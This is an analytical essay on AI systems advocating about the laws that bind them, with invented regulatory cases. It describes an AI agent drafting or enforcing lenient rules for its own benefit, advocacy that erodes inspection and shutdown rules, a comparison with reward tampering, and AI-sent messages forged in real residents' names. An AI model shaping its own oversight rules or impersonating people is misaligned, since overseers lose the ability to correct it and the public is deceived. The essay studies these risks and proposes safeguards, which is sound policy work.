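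The weak point in Nay's argument is the premise that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe. Donors' access, company-funded comments and copied bills may already distort how statutes reflect public values, and AI may add to that distortion or reduce it. Nay expects AI to make some lobbying cheaper for charities and individuals, which could help statutes reflect those values more accurately. His argument works best against influence that doesn't extend any citizen's intentions. He leaves open where a helpful tool becomes a key input to lawmaking, and asks how disclosure laws should change once people have drawn that line.

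O'Keefe and colleagues rely on law's legitimacy more than its accuracy. A US statute must win approval from separate bodies with different electorates, and courts can then review it, strike it down, or settle disputes about its meaning. Advocacy by an AI system removes none of those steps, so their argument still holds when there is a good deal of AI lobbying. It would fail if the steps became formalities, for example if legislators routinely passed AI-written bills they had not read.

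Kolt is more worried about AI systems that hold some of the power themselves. An agent that drafts or enforces a law it must also obey has a perverse incentive. In his example, an agent might write lenient rules on cryptocurrency, or enforce existing ones loosely, so that it and other agents could trade online more easily. Kolt and colleagues raise three objections to giving AI this role. The law may lose legitimacy if people no longer make it, the AI may not meet the usual standards of openness and public explanation, and the system would in effect be writing its own law without authority to do so. They compare the result to regulatory capture and to "legal endogeneity", in which the people or organisations a law is meant to control end up controlling the law. They suggest limiting what AI does in lawmaking and keeping consequential decisions with people who can intervene.

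These objections are weaker against an advocate than against a drafter or a judge, because an advocate has to persuade someone who has the power to decide and can say no. They regain their force if the official has stopped judging for herself, which the dependence check is designed to detect. Kolt also admits that the problem is old, because corporations have long helped shape the laws that govern them. He calls the law's record of dealing with them mixed, so the comparison is only somewhat reassuring.

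The comparison with reward tampering is useful only to a point. An AI system that tampers with its reward changes the signal without convincing anyone that the new signal is better. Bribing the head of the testing office and sending forged letters are similar, because they change the rule without an honest judgement that it should change. Proving that the test misfires is different, because the office examines the proof before deciding. O'Keefe and colleagues draw a similar line when an agent predicts how a court would rule, excluding bribery because a bribe has no bearing on whether the conduct is legal. The free briefings started as information and became more like tampering as the staff lost the ability to check them.

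A regulator can reduce the danger by keeping some measures of safety that advocacy can't change. In the medical example, auditors could report the number of missed illnesses as well as compliance, and compare the system's performance with the limit that applied before the campaign began. The safeguards that Kolt and colleagues want in addition to the law would also make a weakened statute less harmful.

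She should also ask how easily a change could be reversed. If a legislature relaxes a rule on how chatbots identify themselves and people complain, it can restore the rule the next year. A rule that lets inspectors examine a system or order its shutdown is harder to restore, because without inspections people may never discover that they need it. Of the four differences, this one seems to give the best reason for stricter treatment, but only for some constraints.

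### What developers' own rules allow

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The one for Claude models is a "constitution", which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes as the final authority on their behavior. The current version began with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. It gives the highest priority to safety, which here means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model.

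Under the January text, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its opinions, though it may write a persuasive essay if asked. It should also assess Anthropic's policy positions as candidly as anyone else's.

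Under the same document, the legitimacy of power depends on whether its holder gained it through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Anthropic adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This partly answers the problem of a moving standard, because a model that followed the instruction would still support a check after a legislature had repealed it. But this approach would rely on the model's judgement about which checks deserve support and on values that a company chose, and O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid that reliance.

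OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In versions published during 2025, OpenAI allowed its models to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups. It also ruled out steering users towards an agenda of the model's own. Under these rules, a letter that tells a legislator how many jobs her district would lose under the testing bill is probably acceptable, because the number is relevant to her decision, but a letter that exploits her recent bereavement is not.

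Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. The company would rely instead on monitoring for violations of its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in August 2025 that it would loosen its rules by replacing a broad ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters.

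There is little public evidence of how well these rules work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports one success, in which ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The account comes from OpenAI, and a covert foreign operation is an easy case. It doesn't show how ChatGPT responds when a trade association asks for 40 polite letters against a safety bill.

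Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly requires obedience to law, while Kolt observes that Anthropic doesn't include it among its "hard constraints", the rules Claude must never break. A regulator shouldn't rely on either company's document alone, because the developers that write them also lobby on AI law. A company that wants a weaker testing rule has no commercial reason to stop its own model from helping it get one.

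Anthropic's constitution is an early case of AI systems helping to write the rules that govern them. Several Claude models contributed to it and in many cases supplied first drafts. Kolt emphasises that the models did not need to scheme, because people invited them to take part. This case seems less troubling than his cryptocurrency example, since Anthropic disclosed the models' role and its staff decided what to keep. Many employers similarly ask employees to comment on a code of conduct. Anthropic's process would become more troubling if its staff could no longer tell a good draft from a self-serving one.

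### Four possible rules for such a system

A developer or legislature could choose among four rules for an AI system's advocacy about its own constraints. They differ most clearly in what they would allow in the testing example.

| Rule | The developer wants help proving that the test misfires | A patients' charity wants help arguing for a stricter test | The system wants to start its own campaign |
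|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | No | No |
| Answers on request | It may explain the evidence but not argue for a change | It may explain the evidence but not argue for a change | No |
| Named client | Yes, if the office knows who the client is | Yes, if the office knows who the client is | No |
| Open advocacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to the same checks as a person |

The best argument for silence is that people could then be sure the law reflects human choices, at least where AI systems have most to gain. Nobody would need to work out a system's aims or measure how persuasive it is. An evaluator could also test the rule easily, by asking the system for a letter about AI law and seeing whether it writes one.

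It is hard to decide which laws should count. Copyright, privacy, fraud, medical and financial law all limit what AI systems may do, so a strict ban would cover much of the law. A narrow ban, limited to laws that mention AI, would still stop the charity from getting help with a rule meant to protect its patients, while the developer could pay people to write its submissions. Banning only one company's system would achieve little if the developer could use a competitor's, even though the same law binds both systems.

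A system that is limited to answering when asked can still share most of what it knows. An official could ask how often the test gives the wrong result and get a full reply, while people would decide which questions to ask and what to do about the answers. This limit also suits a system that may know more than anyone else about its own failures.

A rule that lets the AI system argue only when asked would probably fail because "asked" would be interpreted too loosely. A company could tell its agent once to "look after our interests in the testing rule", and the agent could treat that as permission to send messages for a year. To prevent this, a developer would have to require a specific question each time. Even then, someone who asks "Is this bill any good?" is inviting an argument, and a slanted answer given to a million people could have more effect than any letter. The rule also gives influence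 to whoever knows what to ask, and that is likely to be the developer.

Under the named-client rule, an agent may argue for a change only on behalf of a person or organisation that it identifies. This rule fits the law best because the client has a right to petition, an interest that officials can take into account, and something to lose if the agent lies. The rule would also let the patients' charity use the same tools as the developer.

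Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers borrow from the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. Such agents must stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when their instructions are unclear. An AI system that writes for the charity may have a conflict of interest, because the company that built it may want the opposite result. The charity and the office should both know which company built the system that wrote the submission.

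A named client may have little real oversight of the advocacy done in its name. The employee in the lobbying disclosure example had 52 hours a quarter to check 2,000 messages, or about 94 seconds each. She might notice a wrong name in that time, but probably not a misleading argument. The rule also doesn't address dependence, since the developer never hid that the free briefings were its own.

The case for open advocacy is stronger than it may seem. Officials who judge an argument by its content don't need to know who or what produced it. A rule that treats everyone alike avoids disputes over how much of a text AI wrote, and is less likely to violate the First Amendment. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contested an accepted reading of the law would cause their own problems, and suggest that law-abiding systems could look for loopholes and help close them. O'Keefe and colleagues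 think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If AI agents rarely break the law, argument may be the main way they can show that a law is bad.

But the checks that work for people depend on human limits. A human advocate gets tired, runs out of money and has a reputation to protect, which limits how much an office has to deal with between reviews. An AI agent acting for nobody may have none of these limits. Some scholars would give AI agents legal rights, to encourage useful trade and make people safer. Kolt replies that legal recognition also helped corporations shape the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends. A legislature that regretted giving AI agents rights would have to reverse its decision while AI agents lobbied against the change.

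For most constraints, the named-client rule seems the best of the four, provided the client has read what the agent sends. Rules that let people inspect, correct or shut down an AI system deserve more caution. A developer could limit its system to answering specific questions about those rules and leave the arguing to people.

Neither rule works well when an AI system finds a fault that nobody has asked about. Suppose a system discovers, while doing other work for its developer, that the required test misses a dangerous kind of model. It can tell the developer, but the developer may prefer the weaker test and keep quiet. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to report such findings to the testing office, whether a person or an AI system made them.

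## Four worked classifications and the responses that fit them

The four cases below are invented, and all concern one proposed rule. A state agency wants to require companies to report, within 72 hours, any incident in which their AI systems cause or nearly cause serious harm. The legislature would then have 60 days to vote to block the rule. The agency's statute requires it to learn of dangerous failures in time to prevent more of them, without needless cost. The agency should depend on that statute and on evidence its staff can check, the legislature should depend on its voters, and neither should depend on a company that would have to report.

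### Case A: one signed comment with data

A company that sells software to hospitals files a four-page comment. It discloses on the first page that an AI system wrote the text and the company's chief engineer signed it. The company argues that "nearly cause" is too broad. Under the draft wording it would have had to report 1,200 events last year, and it says 1,140 of them (95 per cent) were harmless, such as a dosing program rejecting a typing error. It attaches all 1,200 records, without patients' names.

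Agency staff pick 60 records at random and spend ten minutes on each, or ten hours in total. They find that 56 of the events, or 93 per cent, were harmless. The true share is very probably between 84 and 97 per cent, so the company's figure is believable. The staff narrow the wording after checking that it still covers the four dangerous events in their sample.

This case passes every check. The comment is lawful, identifies the company as its source, and gives officials only a reason and the evidence for it. Other hospital suppliers hold similar records, so the agency doesn't depend on this company for information. The rule would bind the company, but the company is arguing openly for itself, as a landlord might about rent control.

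A regulator could still mishandle the comment by screening for AI authorship. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the federal guidance on agency procedure, advises agencies to flag comments identified as computer-generated or store them separately. It defines these as comments whose substance comes from software, whereas the substance here came from hospital records. If an agency moved every comment caught by an AI detector to a separate folder, it might never read the most useful one it received. ACUS also suggests that an agency say in its final rule which computer-generated comments it relied on, which would do no harm here.

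### Case B: 20,000 messages in residents' names

An AI system sends the agency 20,000 messages against the rule. Each has different wording and the name of a real resident. Staff email 400 of the named senders, chosen at random, and reach 100. Of these, 70 say they agreed to the message and 30 say they didn't.

If 30 per cent of all senders never consented, 6,000 messages are false. The usual margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* answers is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 100, the margin is nine percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 21 to 39 per cent, or 4,200 to 7,800 messages.

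That interval assumes that the 100 people who answered resemble the 300 who didn't. They may not. Someone whose name a stranger has used may reply in anger, or may take the agency's email for another piece of junk. The estimate changes a great deal with the assumption:

| The 300 who did not answer | Without consent, out of 400 | Estimate for all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them agreed | 30 (7.5%) | 1,500 |
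| They resemble those who answered | 120 (30%) | 6,000 |
| None of them agreed | 330 (82.5%) | 16,500 |

More emails wouldn't solve this. If staff wrote to 4,000 people and 1,000 answered in the same proportions, the margin of error would shrink to about three points, but the top and bottom rows wouldn't change. Following up with a few of the people who didn't answer would be better. Suppose staff pick 40 of the 300 at random, reach all of them by phone or letter, and 18 deny consent. That is 45 per cent, which suggests about 135 of the 300. Adding the original 30 gives 165 out of 400, or about 8,250 messages, with an interval from roughly 5,900 to 10,600. This interval is wider than the first, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the people who didn't answer.

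Southern California's air district had a much worse problem with non-response. It contacted roughly 175 people, according to Planning Magazine, but only five answered, and three of those denied writing. By the same arithmetic, anywhere from 2 to 99 per cent of the people contacted could have been unaware of their messages.

In the invented case, the agency can conclude that the campaign fails the check for hidden speakers, because even the lowest estimate means 1,500 people spoke without knowing it. Nobody knows who ran the campaign, so the agency can't say whether a company bound by the rule paid for it.

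The law may forbid it too. California's ban on knowingly using AI to impersonate people takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's note *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). A campaign manager who learned of the denials and kept sending messages would likely violate the ban. One who bought a list of supposed supporters in good faith might not.

The agency shouldn't treat the remaining messages as votes, however many there are. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that federal law on rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments and focuses on the substance of distinct arguments. Both authors have had to read and answer public comments as federal officials. They add that a high count can still indicate roughly how much support or opposition a rule has.

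Published comment counts can also be wrong even when no one has forged a name. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a box on the federal comment form that asked how many people a submission represented. Anyone could enter a number up to 999,999, and the website added it to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, one docket rose from 310 comments to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026.

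Legislators have more reason to count objectors, so they should get the estimate and its range along with the total.

### Case C: a free drafting tool

The legislature's research office has six analysts, who write neutral summaries of about 1,000 bills and rules each session. An AI vendor gives the office a free drafting tool, which now drafts 700 of the summaries. An analyst checks each draft, and the summary goes out under the office's name. One of these summaries will explain the incident rule to members before they vote. That rule would require the vendor to report incidents, including any that the drafting tool caused.

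The gift is legal because the legislature's rules allow gifts to the institution. It also does some good. Before the tool arrived, the office managed only 600 summaries, and members' aides struggled through the rest.

The withdrawal test shows how much the office now relies on the vendor. A summary takes six hours to write by hand, or one hour to check if the tool has drafted it. Together, the analysts have 3,600 hours a session. With the tool, they need 700 hours to check the 700 summaries it drafts and 1,800 to write the other 300, a total of 2,500. Without it, they would need 6,000 hours, so 400 bills would go without a summary. If no other supplier could start before the next session, the office fails the test.

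Case C also shows how the merits test can miss a real problem. Suppose the analysts read 50 of the tool's summaries and find no false sentence. Two of them then take ten proposed rules on AI and ten on other industries. Without looking at the drafts, they list the four best arguments for each rule and the four best against, and count how many the tool included:

| Rules | Arguments for the rule | Arguments against the rule |
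|---|---|---|
| Ten on AI | 18 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Ten on other industries | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

The tool leaves out more than half the case for regulating AI and very little of anything else. Every sentence passed the accuracy check because the fault was in what the tool omitted. The vendor may not have intended this and may not even know about it. Members would still vote on the incident rule after reading a summary that makes it look pointless.

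Under Thompson's tendency test, the office's gain is the drafting help, and the vendor's advantage is that its product explains the rule to every member before any critic can. The office needs the help for its work, so this fits institutional corruption closely, whatever the vendor's motive. The summary also has a hidden author, because members think neutral staff wrote it.

### Case D: nine grants and twelve comments

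A trade group for AI companies gives an AI agent a $2 million budget and tells it to build support for lighter regulation. The agent makes lawful grants to nonprofits. Later, 12 nonprofits file similar comments against the incident rule, and a journalist discovers that nine of them had received these grants. Each comment is relevant and makes claims that staff can check.

Nine out of 12 sounds damning, but it can't show whether funded groups were more likely to comment. For that, an investigator needs to know how many groups took the money and stayed silent, and how many similar groups had no grant. Suppose 120 nonprofits in the state work on technology or consumer issues. The same nine comments could come from either of these situations:

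| | Funded groups that commented | Unfunded groups that commented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent funded 90 groups | 9 of 90 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The agent funded 30 groups | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |

In the top row, funding made no difference to whether a group commented. The agent had simply funded most of the sector. A regulator who accused the nine groups of selling their views would be wrong. In the bottom row, funded groups were nine times as likely to comment, a gap that would appear by chance less than one time in 5,000.

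Even in the bottom row, the agent may have picked groups that were going to comment anyway. A fairer comparison is with groups that applied for a grant and narrowly missed out. Suppose there were ten of these and three commented. That would match the funded groups' rate of 30 per cent, and the agent was probably choosing groups that already agreed and liked to speak up. If none of the ten commented, the grants would be the likelier cause, though ten groups are too few to be sure.

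Groups on the same side of an issue tend to repeat the same phrases, so the investigator should measure how closely the three unfunded groups' comments match the trade group's. If the funded groups' comments are no closer to the trade group's, their similar wording means little.

An AI agent may leave better evidence than a human grants officer would. If its log shows that it ranked applicants by how likely they were to comment on the rule, the trade group can hardly claim that the grants were unrelated to the rule. The log would not show why the nonprofits commented, however.

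### Where the tests disagree

The five tests give these results:

| Case | Legal | Merits | Dependence | Exclusion | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: signed comment | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: 20,000 messages | Fail in California from 2027, if the sender knew | Pass for any sound argument | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C: drafting tool | Pass | Pass on accuracy, fail on omissions | Fail | Fail while the office hides the tool's role | Fail |
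| D: nine grants | Pass | Pass | Agency passes; nonprofits unclear | Fail if nobody disclosed the grants | Unclear without a comparison group |

In Case B, the merits test and the exclusion test can both be right. Suppose a message points out that small clinics have no technical staff at weekends, so they would miss a 72-hour deadline that began on a Friday night. That argument is good even if the person named at the bottom never saw it. The merits test should decide how the agency treats the argument, and the exclusion test should decide how it treats the name and the count. ACUS recommends that an agency relying on a comment it knows is falsely attributed should publish a copy without the name and say so in the final rule. But the agency should ignore a claim like "my clinic nearly closed last year", since its value depends on a clinic owner who may not exist.

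Case B passes the tendency test because nobody gave an official anything. Passing means only that the agency has no improper relationship to repair, and is not a defence to forgery.

Case C has the most serious conflict, which is between the merits and dependence tests. The dependence test should prevail because a merits test is only as good as the person who applies it, and analysts who lose the habit of writing summaries will get worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. Passing a check for accuracy this year is therefore weak evidence about next year. The tendency test supports the same conclusion and gives the legislature a reason to act before anyone proves that a vote went wrong.

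The legal test also conflicts with the dependence test in Case C, but passing the legal test only protects the vendor from punishment, and the legislature can still refuse the gift.

The verdict on Case C depends on the vendor's stake in the incident rule and in about 40 other bills each session that affect its business. If a company with no such stake supplied the same tool, the office would have only a continuity problem.

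In Case D, the agency should use the merits test to decide how seriously to take each argument and the exclusion test to decide how many independent voices to count. It received 12 comments, but the nine funded groups and the trade group should count as one source until someone shows otherwise, which leaves four sources. The tendency test has to wait for the comparison group. Here it applies mainly to the nonprofits, because they received the money and the agency's officials got nothing. Asking for disclosure makes sense even if the grants changed nobody's mind, whereas a false accusation could ruin a small charity.

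### Matching the response to the finding

| Finding | Response | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A sound argument from a named speaker | Answer it | A |
| Names used without consent | Check senders and remove false names | B |
| An adviser with a stake in the decision | Recusal | C |
| An office that can't manage without one supplier | A second supplier or in-house expertise | C |
| Funding that nobody could see | Disclosure | D |
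| A system that acts without enough human oversight | Limits on the system | B, C and D |

The most useful international standard for these responses is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), which covers attempts to influence the public and the media as well as officials. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. The 2024 text replaced the narrower *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2010), which said that communication already on the public record, such as a response to a consultation, shouldn't count as lobbying. Under the 2010 text, none of the comments in Cases A, B and D would have counted.

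The current recommendation is that governments publish a "footprint" of each decision, showing who tried to influence it, what they submitted and what officials did to include other people. For the incident rule, a good footprint would contain the hospital company's data, the estimate of false messages, the drafting tool's role and the nine grants.

The recommendation mentions AI tools in its preamble as a new channel of influence, but sets no specific rules for them. Its definition of a lobbying actor covers people and legal entities, so the agent in Case D isn't an actor, though the trade group is responsible for what the agent does. An agent with no client would also fall outside the definition.

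#### Disclosure

The OECD recommends that lobbying organisations disclose money they give to others for lobbying. The trade group could answer that its grants were for general support. The OECD partly closes this gap by also recommending that lobbying organisations, including nonprofits, disclose their own sources of finance above a reasonable threshold. If the threshold applied only to single payments of $5,000 or more, an agent could avoid it by splitting a $50,000 grant into 11 smaller ones, so the threshold should apply to a year's total. Knowing the funder's name may not be enough either, because, as the OECD warns elsewhere, a legal entity's identity may not reveal who ultimately benefits from the lobbying.

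Disclosure burdens honest groups. Donors to an unpopular cause may stop giving if their names become public, and a charity with two employees has less time for forms than a trade group does. The 2010 text warned that the burden of compliance shouldn't keep people from reaching their government. A high disclosure threshold would protect most individual donors.

Thompson notes that transparency alone may be counterproductive in developed democracies, though research on developing countries suggests its benefits may appear only in the long term. He thinks transparency has to come with clear responsibility for acting on what it reveals. If the agency publishes the nine grants and then writes that 12 independent groups oppose the rule, disclosure has achieved nothing. A named official should have to explain how the agency counted the groups.

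#### Checking senders

The check in Case B takes fairly little staff time. The 400 emails can go out automatically, and 40 follow-ups at half an hour each take 20 hours. The main burden on legitimate advocates is that some will feel accused or worry about why the government is contacting them. ACUS distinguishes software that checks whether a commenter is human from systems that make people prove who they are. The software is easier on commenters, but it won't detect a real person submitting a letter in someone else's name.

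The Bay Area's air district has indicated that it may replace emailed comments with a website form, the Los Angeles Times reported. A form makes verification easier but commenting a little harder, especially for people used to replying by email. The volume limit in California's new law could also affect genuine commenters. Someone who uses AI to comment on 30 rules a month may look automated even if she has read all 30, so an agency should speak to her before discarding any of her comments.

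#### Recusal

In Case C, the office can stop using the tool for the 40 bills and rules per session that affect the vendor. Writing those summaries by hand adds at most 200 hours, which brings the total to 2,700 hours out of 3,600, so the office can start immediately. The OECD recommends conflict-of-interest rules for any outside person or consultancy that gives a government advice or expertise. It doesn't mention software, but a vendor whose product advises on the vendor's own obligations has the same conflict. Thompson compares such rules to abstinence, since they require officials to avoid circumstances that have led to corruption before.

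Members would lose a source of information, because the vendor may know more than anyone else in the state about how AI incidents happen. The legislature should invite the vendor to submit a signed comment like the one in Case A.

#### Replacing the support

Recusal deals with the slanted summary but not with the dependence on the vendor, which could still threaten to withdraw the tool a week before the vote. A ban would be worse because it would leave 400 bills without a summary, and members would probably turn to lobbyists to explain them.

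Thompson's principle is that a reform must replace the benefit it removes, so the legislature has to find the help elsewhere. Writing all 1,000 summaries by hand would take another 2,400 hours, or four more analysts, which would cost $400,000 a year at $100,000 each. A second AI supplier would cost less, and the office could keep working if the vendor left. But any AI supplier would have to report incidents under the rule, so both might benefit from slanting the summaries the same way. The best arrangement is probably a second supplier for ordinary bills and analysts for the 40 that affect AI companies.

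The legislature should make the change for all members at once. Thompson describes a collective action problem in which a politician who alone gives up a corrupting advantage falls behind rivals who keep it. If one member refused to read the tool's summaries, she would know less than her colleagues about 700 bills, and the office would be as dependent as before.

If the state banned the grants in Case D without replacing them, some of the nine groups might have to stop commenting, even on subjects where the trade group has no interest. The trade group could instead pay into a fund that an independent board distributes. It might give less once it can't choose the recipients, and public money might have to cover the difference. The OECD also asks officials to seek out the views of people the process tends to miss, which costs much less. Three phone calls to patients' groups could improve the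 incident rule more than a new fund would. Transparency International's *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* argues that governments must apply the text in ways that make influence more equal, and a rule that only took money away from charities would make it less equal.

#### Limits on the system

Recusal is the better limit for the drafting tool. Limiting it to answers on request, one of the four possible rules for AI advocacy discussed earlier, wouldn't help much, because a bill summary is an answer to a request and the tool could still leave out the same arguments.

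In Case D, the trade group could require one of its staff to approve any grant to an organisation that comments on rules. That would mean at most 90 approvals, and someone would be answerable for the choices. The requirement would slow down ordinary grants, and a charity that needed money by Friday might not get it in time.

In Case B, the developer could stop the system from signing a letter for anyone who hasn't confirmed the text. A tenants' association with 300 members would then need each member's confirmation before sending that member's letter. Some members would forget, and the association might lose a third of its signatures to a rule aimed at forgers. It could avoid most of that loss by sending one letter in its own name that states how many members voted for it.
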